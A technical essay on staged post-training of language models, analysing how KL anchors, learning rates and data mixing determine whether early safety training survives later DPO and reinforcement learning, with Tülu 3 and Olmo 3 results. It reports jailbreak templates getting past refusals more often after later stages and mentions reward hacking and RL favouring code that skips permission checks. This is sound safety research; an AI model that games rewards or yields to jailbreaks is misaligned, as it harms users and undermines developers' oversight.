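# Aligning a Model in Stages: What Later Training Preserves and Erases

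## Training in stages, and what each stage is held to

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Its developers first train it to predict text from a very large corpus. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name, followed by fragments of web text about gambling law and plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which was made by further training the same base model, answered in two sentences and stopped.

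Post-training is all the training between those two models. During it, developers teach most of what makes a model safe, such as refusing to help with a weapon even when a user writes a prompt designed to get around the refusal (a jailbreak). They do this in stages. Each stage is a training run with its own data and objective, and it starts from the weights the previous run produced. Safety examples tend to come early, and the final stage may contain none. In that case, any refusals the finished model makes must have survived training on something else.

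### One model, three objectives

Tülu 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI released its data, its code and a copy of the model after every stage. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes three training stages, which the team applied to Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. It trains the model to imitate example responses, here to 939,344 prompts, with people or stronger models supplying the responses. *Suan* (2026) gives the usual objective, which training makes as small as possible:

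$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the example response, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that response. The objective is to make the example responses as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include the model that the run started from, so ordinary SFT has no explicit penalty for moving away from it. About 12% of Tülu 3's SFT prompts came from three safety collections. When Lambert and colleagues left them out, the 8B model's average safety score after SFT was 74.7 instead of 93.1.

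Preference tuning follows. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked better than the other. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model $r$ that scores the better response higher, then train the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right]$$

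The second term brings in the past. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the anchor, or reference model: a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the one SFT produced. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the new distribution over responses lies from the anchor's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Suppose a user asks for a phishing email and the model can only refuse or write the email. The anchor refuses 90% of the time, and the newly trained model 60%. The divergence is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.1)$, or about 0.31 nats. It would be zero for an unchanged model and $\ln 10$, about 2.3, for one that never refused. Changes for the better also increase the divergence, so raising refusals from 90% to 99% would give 0.07 nats.

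Beta sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence from the anchor, so a higher beta permits less change. The objective's exact solution is the anchor's probabilities reweighted by reward. *Suan* describes the penalty as a way to prevent degenerate language and reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what its developers intended. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) states the common view that the penalty stabilises training and preserves capabilities from pretraining. Neither paper mentions preserving safety training from an earlier stage, so if the anchor does that too, it is a by-product.

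Tülu 3 used direct preference optimization (DPO), which dispenses with the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. With $y_c$ the better response, $y_r$ the worse, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, DPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

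Both fractions compare the model with the anchor. Before the first update the two are identical, so both logarithms are zero and $\sigma$ returns 0.5. Training then raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. For $\sigma$ to reach 0.9, beta times the gap between the two logarithms must be about 2.2. That requires a gap of about 22 nats at a beta of 0.1, but only 2.2 at a beta of 1. This is why a higher beta keeps the model nearer the anchor here as well. But the formula has no KL term, and it compares the model with the anchor only on the responses in the dataset.

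Lambert and colleagues divided each logarithm by the response's length in tokens and set beta to 5. This is equivalent to a beta of 0.1 in the plain formula for a 50-token response, and 0.01 for a 500-token response. Beta values from different methods therefore can't be compared directly.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes its own responses, a program checks them, and the reward is $v(x,y) = 10$ for a correct one and 0 otherwise:

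$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[v(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right]$$

This is the RLHF objective with a checker in place of the reward model and the DPO-trained model as the new anchor. Lambert and colleagues tried a range of betas and found that lower values let the model move further from the anchor and usually reduced its average score across all tests. They settled on 0.05 for the 8B model. At that value, the penalty for giving up the phishing refusal altogether would be 2.3 × 0.05, or about 0.12 points, compared with a reward of 10 for one right answer in mathematics. Even this small penalty applies only to prompts in the run. The 29,946 prompts were mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints, and none was included to teach safety.

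### Two published pipelines

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the same institute's later family of models. The family's two main branches are Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Both go through the same kinds of stages as Tülu 3, but the Instruct branch starts from the Think model produced by SFT.

| | Tülu 3 8B | Olmo 3 Think 7B | Olmo 3 Instruct 7B |
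|---|---|---|---|
| SFT starts from | Llama 3.1 base | Olmo 3 base | Think, after SFT |
| SFT examples | 939,344 | 2,268,468 | 2,152,112 |
| Safety share of SFT | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 271,409 | 150,000 | 259,922 |
| Beta in DPO, length-normalised | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning prompts | 29,946 | 104,869 | 171,950 |
| Safety category in those prompts | none | none | none |
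| KL penalty in reinforcement learning | beta 0.05 | removed | removed |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives a common rationale for the order. SFT goes first because it takes little compute and because reinforcement learning has nothing to grade until the model can produce a valid attempt. DPO goes second so that taste and safety are in place before the last stage optimizes hard for task reward, which might otherwise remove a guardrail to gain a few points of completion rate. This is sensible, but it assumes that a guardrail put in place earlier will survive the last stage, which the ordering alone cannot guarantee.

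The middle stage also wasn't mainly about safety in either recipe. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated candidate responses for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not harmlessness, and these ratings determined the better response in each pair. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took the better response from a large model (Qwen3 32B) and the worse one from a small model of the same family (Qwen3 0.6B), so that each pair showed a difference in ability. Further SFT on the large model's responses lowered their development model's average from 70.3 to 64.5, while training it to prefer those responses to the small model's raised the average to 72.9. Both teams included safety prompts at this stage, but the training signal for those prompts was general rather than specific to safety.

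In the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, programs checked mathematics, code and instruction-following, and another language model graded open-ended chat. Some of the chat prompts came from Tülu 3's SFT data, so they may have included a few safety prompts. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty to allow less restricted updates, and they report that training stayed stable without it.

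### Three things that hold a model near its past

An explicit penalty is only one of the reasons why a model might still resemble its predecessor.

The second constraint is the stage's starting point and learning rate. Each stage begins with the previous stage's weights, and developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, from one stage to the next. For Tülu 3 8B, it fell from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ in SFT to $5 \times 10^{-7}$ in DPO and $3 \times 10^{-7}$ in RLVR. The 70B model's divergence from its anchor stayed well below 1 nat throughout RLVR. Lambert and colleagues attributed this to a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-7}$; with a higher rate, divergence could rise sharply early in training and lower scores. It is unclear how much the penalty contributed, because their report gives that run's beta as 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another. Small updates can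 still add up over a long run. In Olmo 3's unpenalised run, divergence grew gradually during training, and the team later extended the 32B Think run from 750 steps to 2,300.

The third way to preserve earlier training is to mix old data into the new. About half of the preference pairs for Tülu 3 8B reused prompts from SFT, but most of the responses were new, so the model was not necessarily trained on the old answers again. Mixing works even when the training objective has no term that keeps the model close to its earlier version, and unlike a general penalty, it can target a particular behaviour.

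In SFT, only the starting weights and any old data the developer mixes in help preserve earlier behaviour. In principle, an SFT run on a safety-trained model is therefore less constrained than a reinforcement learning run with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Whether it forgets more in practice also depends on how much the new examples differ from what the model already does.

### How the sequence grew

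When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the accepted recipe was OpenAI's for InstructGPT: SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, a reward model, and one round of reinforcement learning against it. Meta documented five rounds of RLHF for Llama 2. DeepSeek R1's training, as Lambert recounts, alternated between methods, with a short SFT run, long reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, SFT again on about 800,000 examples, and then a mixed round of reinforcement learning. By 2026 several developers had begun to train specialist models in parallel, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and to merge them by distillation. In this method, one student model learns to match its teachers on text the student writes. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. GLM-5 went through three reinforcement learning stages before its merge. Safety training can now happen several runs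 before the one that produces the released model, or on a different branch.

### Persist, compound, wash out

To say that early safety "survives" is vague until someone says what to measure. Take an early stage A, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and a later stage B, which teaches mathematics. Let $s_0$ be the refusal rate before either, $s_A$ the rate after A, $s_{AB}$ the rate after both, and $s_B$ the rate for a model that went through B alone. Persistence is the share of A's effect that remains:

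$$P = \frac{s_{AB} - s_B}{s_A - s_0}$$

The effect persists if $P$ is near 1, washes out if $P$ is near 0, and compounds if $P$ is above 1, meaning the later stage has enlarged it. Suppose A raises refusals from 20% to 90%, B lowers them to 76%, and a model trained with B alone refuses 30% of the time. Then $P$ is 46/70, or 0.66. Without the B-only model, we would have to use $s_0$ in place of $s_B$, which would give 0.8 and attribute to A ten percentage points that B produces by itself.

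The fourth model requires an extra training run, so researchers often settle for a simple difference. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) measures erosion as the refusal rate after SFT minus the rate after DPO. Its two models differed only in the last part of pretraining, where one trained on safety text and the other on ordinary web text. The safety-text model refused slightly less than the other after SFT, but it lost less during the same DPO run and ended with a higher refusal rate. A score taken at the end of a stage therefore does not show how firmly the behaviour is fixed. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction to measure what safety training itself erodes, defining the "alignment tax" as a model's general score before safety training minus its score after.

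A falling refusal rate can mean that the model has become less safe or that it refuses fewer harmless requests, and only a test with both harmful and harmless requests can distinguish the two. A change of a point or two between stages may also be noise, since three SFT runs of Tülu 3 70B that differed only in their random seed had overall averages between 70.0 and 72.6.

A later stage can also erase some effects of earlier training while preserving others. Ettinger and colleagues ran Instruct SFT on top of the Think model with no KL penalty, and the written-out reasoning vanished from its answers. Yet an intermediate version scored 47.8 on average, against 44.5 for one that had skipped the Think stage, so some benefit of the earlier training persisted.

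Researchers fall roughly into three camps on whether safety learned in early stages survives later ones. The first holds that later stages erase it, because they reward something else and the anchor does little to prevent the change. The second holds that it mostly persists, because later stages change the model only slightly. The third holds that the result depends on what each stage rewards and on the order of the stages.

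## What an anchor keeps and loses in theory

The three camps could all accept the same account of an ideal model, though they disagree about real ones. If a stage with a KL penalty fully optimized its objective, and the model could represent any distribution over responses, a short formula would give the result exactly. Applying the formula to each stage in turn shows how much of an early safety stage's effect remains and what it takes to cancel it.

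### The optimum of one stage

Fix a prompt, and write $\pi(y)$ for the probability of response $y$ to it. The stage maximises

$$F(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

To find the best distribution, multiply each response's probability under the anchor by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then divide by the total, $Z$, so that the results sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

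Solving this for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \ln(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta \ln Z$. When we put that into $F$, the anchor's probabilities cancel:

$$F(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every $\pi$. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the single best choice. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) calls this result classical, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) built DPO on it. DPO's ideal solution is the same $\pi^*$, provided that the probability of an annotator preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards. The formula therefore covers both later stages of a pipeline like Tülu 3's, but not SFT, which has no anchor.

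Suppose a base model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.20 and complies otherwise. A safety stage gives a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, with a beta of 0.25. Refusal gets a weight of $e^{4}$, or 54.6, and compliance a weight of 1. The odds of refusal (its probability divided by that of compliance) rise from 0.25 to 13.65, so the probability of refusal rises to 0.93.

Only the difference between the two rewards affects the odds. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the optimum unchanged, because it multiplies each response's weight and $Z$ by the same factor. So a mathematics checker that gives both a refusal and a phishing email a reward of 0 doesn't change the odds between them.

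The anchor also limits what a stage can introduce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that a response with zero probability under the anchor keeps zero probability. As beta approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward responses the anchor can produce. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) similarly finds, in a model with two kinds of behaviour, old and new, that a target of this form can preserve or reweight only the kinds the frozen anchor already has.

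In practice this is a weak barrier, because language models give almost every response some tiny probability, and a tiny probability times a huge weight can be large. With Tülu 3's reward of 10 and beta of 0.05, the weight on a correct answer is $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$.

### Anchoring each stage to the last

The next stage trains for helpfulness, with a reward of 1 for complying and 0 for refusing, a beta of 0.5, and the safety-trained model as its anchor. Compliance gets a weight of $e^{2}$, or 7.39, so the odds of refusal fall from 13.65 to 1.85, and the probability of refusal falls from 0.93 to 0.65.

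The same substitution works for any number of stages. Each stage multiplies the previous model's probabilities by an exponential, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Starting from a model $\pi_0$, after $n$ stages that each use the previous optimum as anchor,

$$\pi_n(y) = \frac{1}{Z_n}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(y)}{\beta_1} + \frac{r_2(y)}{\beta_2} + \dots + \frac{r_n(y)}{\beta_n}\right)$$

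In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) proved that training a model for helpfulness and then for safety has the same optimum as training it once on a weighted sum of both rewards. In the example, the two stages are equivalent to a single stage with a beta of 0.25 and a reward of 1 for refusing and 0.5 for complying. Wachi and colleagues note that their proof needs the identity $e^{x+y} = e^x e^y$, so it holds for the KL penalty used in these objectives but not for other measures of divergence.

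An early reward therefore never drops out of the sum, although later rewards can outweigh it. In the example, the safety stage adds 4 to the logarithm of the odds of refusal and the helpfulness stage subtracts 2. A second identical helpfulness stage would cancel the safety stage exactly and return the refusal rate to 0.20, and a third would take it to 0.03. At a beta of 0.1, a single stage with the same helpfulness reward would subtract 10, more than all three combined, and the model would refuse less than once in a thousand times. The sum would still include the safety stage's 4, but it would have almost no visible effect on behaviour.

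Everything changes if the second stage uses the base model as its anchor. These are the probabilities of refusal after the second stage:

| Second stage's reward | Anchor: safety-trained model | Anchor: base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for complying, 0 for refusing | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| The same for both | 0.93 | 0.20 |

With the base model as anchor, the safety stage has no influence on the optimum, because the formula contains the anchor but not the weights from which the run started. Where the reward is the same for both answers, the penalty alone would pull a run that began at 0.93 back to 0.20 if it continued to the optimum. Advice to preserve safety by adding a KL penalty is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the anchor, since a penalty towards a model without safety training reduces refusals.

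The persistence measure $P$, which compares the full sequence with a model that skipped the safety stage, is zero in both rows of the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, it is 1 when the second stage rewards both answers equally and 0.84 before rounding when the second stage rewards compliance. The safety stage's effect on the log-odds is intact in both cases. The second value is below 1 because $P$ is measured in probabilities, and a shift of 4 in the log-odds changes a probability less near 0 or 1 than in between.

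Part of this result holds for any sequence of training runs, even runs that ruin the model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula to compute a reward from any pair of models, as beta times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so one could write any sequence of runs as a sum of such terms. The part that could be false is the prediction that a later stage's term does not depend on the earlier stages. For example, the helpfulness stage should subtract 2 from the log-odds of refusal whether its anchor refuses 93% of the time or 20%. An experimenter could test this by running the same stage from two different anchors and comparing the shifts.

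A sum also does not depend on the order of its terms, so at the optimum it does not matter whether safety or helpfulness comes first. Wachi and colleagues tried both orders on a 7-billion-parameter model and found broadly comparable results. Some settings left a gap, which they tentatively attributed to optimisation error or the model's limited capacity. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a study of two-stage DPO, accuracy on harmlessness pairs ended at 61.4% with harmlessness first and 59.7% with helpfulness first.

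Replacing the anchor during a stage has the same effect as adding another stage. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that periodically updates the reference model so that the trained model can move meaningfully away from its first checkpoint. If a developer updated the anchor once during the helpfulness stage, and training reached the optimum both before and after, the reward would enter the sum twice. Refusals would end at 0.20 instead of 0.65, even though beta stayed at 0.5.

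### When a reward moves safety

With more than two possible responses, following the odds of each pair becomes awkward. There is a compact expression for the average instead. Let $s(y)$ be the safety of a response, from 0 to 1, and let $w(y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}$ be the weight it receives. Expected safety at the optimum is the weighted average under the anchor:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s\,w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

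By the definition of covariance, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s\,w]$ equals $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w] + \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s,w)$. Substituting this and subtracting the anchor's own expected safety leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Its main theorem gives the right-hand side as an upper bound on the size of the change, but the proof establishes the equality, which is more useful because it also gives the direction.

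The helpfulness stage provides a check. Under its anchor, refusal has probability 0.932, safety 1 and weight 1, while compliance has probability 0.068, safety 0 and weight 7.39. The mean weight is 0.932 + 0.068 × 7.39, or 1.436. Mean safety and the mean of safety times weight are both 0.932, so the covariance is 0.932 − 0.932 × 1.436, or −0.406. Dividing by the mean weight gives −0.28, which is the fall in mean safety from 0.93 to 0.65.

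Expected safety stays the same whenever the covariance is zero. This happens when all responses to the prompt get the same reward, as when the mathematics checker scores responses to a request for a phishing email. It also happens when the anchor's responses to the prompt are all equally safe. Cho and colleagues emphasise a third case, in which safety and reward both vary but are statistically independent. Under that assumption, they conclude that the optimum is exactly as safe as the anchor.

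Reward and safety have to be independent among the anchor's own responses to a given prompt. This is easy to believe for arithmetic, since correct and incorrect solutions are equally harmless. It is less clear for coding. If programs that skip a permission check pass their tests more often, reward and safety are negatively correlated on those prompts, and the stage will favour the unsafe programs even though its developers never meant to reward them.

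The identity also shows how far safety could fall. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and beta is very small. Passing responses then get nearly all the weight, and the optimum is the anchor restricted to the responses that pass. The change in safety becomes the average safety of the anchor's passing responses minus the average safety of all its responses. A developer could estimate this before training by sampling from the anchor and grading each response for both correctness and safety. If 90% of all the anchor's programs are safe but only 70% of those that pass are, the stage could lower safety by up to 20 percentage points on that prompt.

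### How small steps add up

Developers usually measure a model's divergence from the current stage's anchor. This divergence can be small at every stage even if the model ends up far from where it started.

The natural tool here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of responses. If the total variation between two models is 0.1 on some prompt, their refusal rates on it differ by at most 10 percentage points. Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, set out the two facts needed. Pinsker's inequality caps total variation at $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The triangle inequality makes the total variation between the first model and the last no greater than the sum over the steps between them. Together they give

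$$|s_n - s_0| \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}_i}{2}}$$

where $s_0$ and $s_n$ are the refusal rates before the first stage and after the last, and $\mathrm{KL}_i$ is the divergence of stage $i$ from its own anchor. A stage with a divergence of 0.02 nats can shift the refusal rate by at most 0.1. Five such stages permit a total shift of up to 0.5.

This bound is fairly tight, unlike many of its kind. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and each of five stages uses its full allowance of 0.02 nats to reduce refusals, the rate would fall to 84%, 76%, 67%, 57% and then 47%. The five divergences add up to 0.1 nats, but the final model's divergence from the first is 0.57 nats.

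The discrepancy arises because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) shows that doubling a small update to a model's weights roughly quadruples the divergence. Five equal steps in the same direction therefore produce about 25 times the divergence of one, or 0.5 nats here. If the steps point in unrelated directions, the divergences only add, to 0.1 nats, and Pinsker's inequality then limits the total shift to 0.22. The danger of a long pipeline thus depends a good deal on whether its stages push the same way. Comparing the last model with the first would reveal this, but the divergences of the individual stages cannot.

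Cho and colleagues offer a different worst-case bound for a single stage, the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each response's probability. For the helpfulness stage in the example, the bound is 1.12, which rules out nothing because a refusal rate can't change by more than 1. Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter limit of 0.41, based on a KL divergence of 0.34 nats, and the actual fall is 0.28. The guarantee that safety drift stays "explicitly bounded" even in bad cases is true, but it has little practical value for a stage that changes the model this much.

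### Training stops before the optimum

Everything so far except the accumulation bound describes the exact optimum, which real runs seldom get near. Cho and colleagues used a beta of 0.0001 for their 7B model and 0.001 for their 32B model, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. At the optimum, the odds of a correct answer would be multiplied by $e^{10{,}000}$ for the 7B model and $e^{1{,}000}$ for the 32B model, and both would solve practically every training problem that the anchor had any chance of solving. The 32B model's score on a test set of competition mathematics rose from 81.6% to 82.2%. Although these were not training problems, such a small gain suggests the run ended far from the optimum.

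Stopping early may preserve much of what the penalty is usually credited with preserving. Zhang describes an update anchored to the policy that produced the latest data, and identifies it as one iteration of mirror descent, a standard optimisation method. In the ideal case, each such update with a fixed reward multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so $K$ updates multiply them by $e^{Kr/\beta}$. A single stage anchored to the starting model has the same optimum when its beta is divided by $K$, so fewer updates correspond to a higher beta. A short run with no fixed anchor, such as the reinforcement learning in Olmo 3, could then end up where some run penalised for moving away from the same starting weights would have ended. Actual training only approximates these updates, so the theory gives a reason to expect this resemblance but doesn't prove it. Even so, it shows that beta alone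 is a poor guide to how much a stage preserves, which has to be determined by experiment.

The updates can also differ from those that would optimise the objective. Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. The responses come from a slightly older copy of the model, so a correct estimate of the penalty has to weight each one by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce it than the older copy was. Zhang and colleagues found that GRPO's penalty omits this weight. As a result, the updates generally don't follow the gradient of the penalised objective, and training may not move the model toward $\pi^*$.

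The theory also assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses. But a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so changing its answers to one prompt may change its answers to another.

### The penalty applies only to the stage's own prompts

That last point matters most for safety, because the penalty covers only the prompts in the run. If those are all mathematics problems, the objective does not include the model's answers to a request for a phishing email.

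This differs from the case in which the reward is the same for every response. If the prompts include harmful requests and the reward is the same for refusing and complying, any change in how the model responds to them incurs a penalty and adds no reward, so the optimum preserves refusals. If the prompts include no harmful requests, changing the responses to such requests incurs no penalty. The optimum on those requests is then undefined, and a model that refuses all of them scores the same as one that refuses none, as long as both answer the mathematics prompts the same way. Which model training produces depends on how changes to the weights spread from one kind of prompt to another, which the formula doesn't describe.

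This gap limits what Cho and colleagues' theorem can explain. Their proof treats each prompt separately, which is valid for prompts in the training set. But they trained on mathematics and tested on harmful requests that the penalty did not cover. Harmfulness barely changed, but the theorem can't explain this without an added assumption about how behaviour carries over from mathematics to harmful requests.

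Including a few harmful requests in the run is of limited help, because the average divergence can stay small even when the model's answers to those requests change a lot. Suppose 1% of the prompts are harmful requests and the average divergence over the whole run is 0.02 nats. If the model's answers to everything else stayed the same, the divergence on the harmful requests would be 2 nats, enough to take a model from refusing 90% of them to refusing 5%. The penalty would still discourage such a change on each of those prompts, but the average alone would not show whether it had happened.

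A guarantee about safety has to come from prompts that test safety. A theorem in *TMS* (2026) limits the change in a model's score on held-out tasks by its divergence from the base model, measured on the evaluation prompts. Jung and colleagues apply the same idea to choosing SFT examples. They set aside reference prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same, then select training examples that improve the target skill while keeping the estimated divergence on those prompts within a set limit. Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the average probability of an undesirable response to those prompts can rise. To get a safety guarantee for a training run on mathematics, a developer would have to collect harmful requests and measure the divergence on the model's answers to them.

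## The case that later stages erase earlier safety

The pessimistic view follows almost directly from the theory, in which a later stage can cancel earlier safety training by rewarding compliance, or fail to preserve it by training only on mathematics. Either can happen without any harmful examples in the training data. If real training works this way, a model should be safest right after the last stage that taught safety directly, and become less safe after that.

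### Tülu 3 was safest after SFT

The safety scores that Lambert and colleagues published for Tülu 3 peak after SFT at all three sizes:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

Each figure is an average over six benchmarks, and a classifier called WildGuard labels each response as a refusal or not. DPO caused most of the loss. At 8B, it accounts for 5.9 of the 7.6 points lost, and RLVR accounts for the other 1.7. At 405B, RLVR recovered a little over half of the points lost during DPO.

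The loss of six or seven points was very uneven across benchmarks. On HarmBench, which consists of plain harmful requests, the 8B model refused 98.4% after SFT and 94.7% at the end. The Do-Anything-Now benchmark puts the same kind of request inside jailbreak templates. On it, the 8B model's refusals fell from 88.3% after SFT to 69.7% after DPO and 62.0% after RLVR, so the share of jailbreaks that got through more than tripled, from 11.7% to 38.0%. For the 70B model, that share rose fivefold, from 6.3% to 32.3%. This benchmark accounts for 57% of the 8B model's total decline and 70% of the 70B model's.

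The models could be refusing less partly because they stopped refusing harmless requests. The 8B model's score on XSTest, which mixes 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that sound unsafe, rose from 90.4 to 93.3 over the same two stages. But every Do-Anything-Now prompt is harmful, so fewer refusals there can't be an improvement.

The share of the safety training that disappeared is harder to estimate. Without safety data in SFT, the 8B model scored 74.7, so that data added 18.4 points. The finished model scores 10.8 points above 74.7, which would mean that 59% of the gain persisted. This assumes that DPO and RLVR would have left the model without safety data at 74.7. True persistence is lower than 59% if those stages would have made that model safer, as they might have because DPO reused some safety prompts, and higher if they would have made it less safe.

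The way developers choose models makes such losses easy to accept. Lambert and colleagues picked their final 8B checkpoint for its scores on mathematics and instruction-following. The model's average across all benchmarks, including safety, rose from 60.6 after SFT to 65.1 because gains on other benchmarks outweighed the safety loss.

### Twelve checkpoints of Olmo 3

Tülu 3's safety average mixes harmful and harmless prompts. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used only harmful ones to test twelve released versions of Olmo 3 7B. They took 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and 436 from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of request that a model might be expected to refuse. Each model answered each prompt once. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether the final answer was safe.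 For SORRY-Bench they also used that benchmark's own judge, a version of Mistral 7B, which counts many more answers as compliance. The figures are percentages of unsafe answers, so lower is better:

| Olmo 3 7B | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 | 55.4 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 | 46.3 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 | 34.6 |
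| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 14.2 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 | 24.9 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 | 24.1 |
| RL only: instruction-following | 10.3 | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| RL only: mixed | 20.2 | 25.8 | 37.2 |
| RL only: code | 25.7 | 32.8 | 47.3 |
| RL only: mathematics | 35.1 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
| RL only: general | 55.7 | 59.3 | 89.0 |

DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches, on both benchmarks and under both judges. This happened even though 11,881 (about 6%) of the 200,000 prompts that Ettinger and colleagues list for Think's DPO stage came from safety collections. But the developers had not picked the preferred responses for safety.

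Reinforcement learning then undid some of the damage. On SORRY-Bench it lowered the rate in both branches, but on AILuminate it lowered Think's rate and raised Instruct's again, to 9.8%, twice the rate after SFT. Neither finished model matched the Instruct SFT checkpoint on either benchmark.

That last comparison is unfair to the Think branch, which never went through Instruct SFT. Compared with its own SFT checkpoint, the finished Think model is slightly safer on SORRY-Bench and slightly less safe on AILuminate. The Instruct branch's apparent loss on SORRY-Bench, from 3.0% to 3.9%, is also too small to be meaningful, because the same SFT checkpoint scored 3.9% when Latif and colleagues ran it a second time. The Instruct branch's loss on AILuminate is more reliable, since its 9.8% is well above the SFT checkpoint's scores of 4.8% and 5.4% in the two runs.

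Measured against the base model, the later stages erased part of SFT's safety gain in the Instruct branch and very little of it in the Think branch. SFT cut the Instruct branch's unsafe rate on AILuminate by 30.6 points from the base model's 35.4%, and the finished model keeps 25.6 of those points, or 84%. On SORRY-Bench it keeps 97.5% of the reduction, or 76% under the benchmark's own judge. The Think branch keeps between 93% and 104% of its reduction, depending on the benchmark and judge.

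A later stage can make a model safer. Instruct SFT, which started from the Think SFT checkpoint, lowered the unsafe rate from 8.9% to 3.0% on SORRY-Bench and from 13.8% to 4.8% on AILuminate. About 5% of its examples taught safety. So the claim that later stages erase safety can apply only to stages that don't teach safety directly.

#### Reinforcement learning with nothing to preserve

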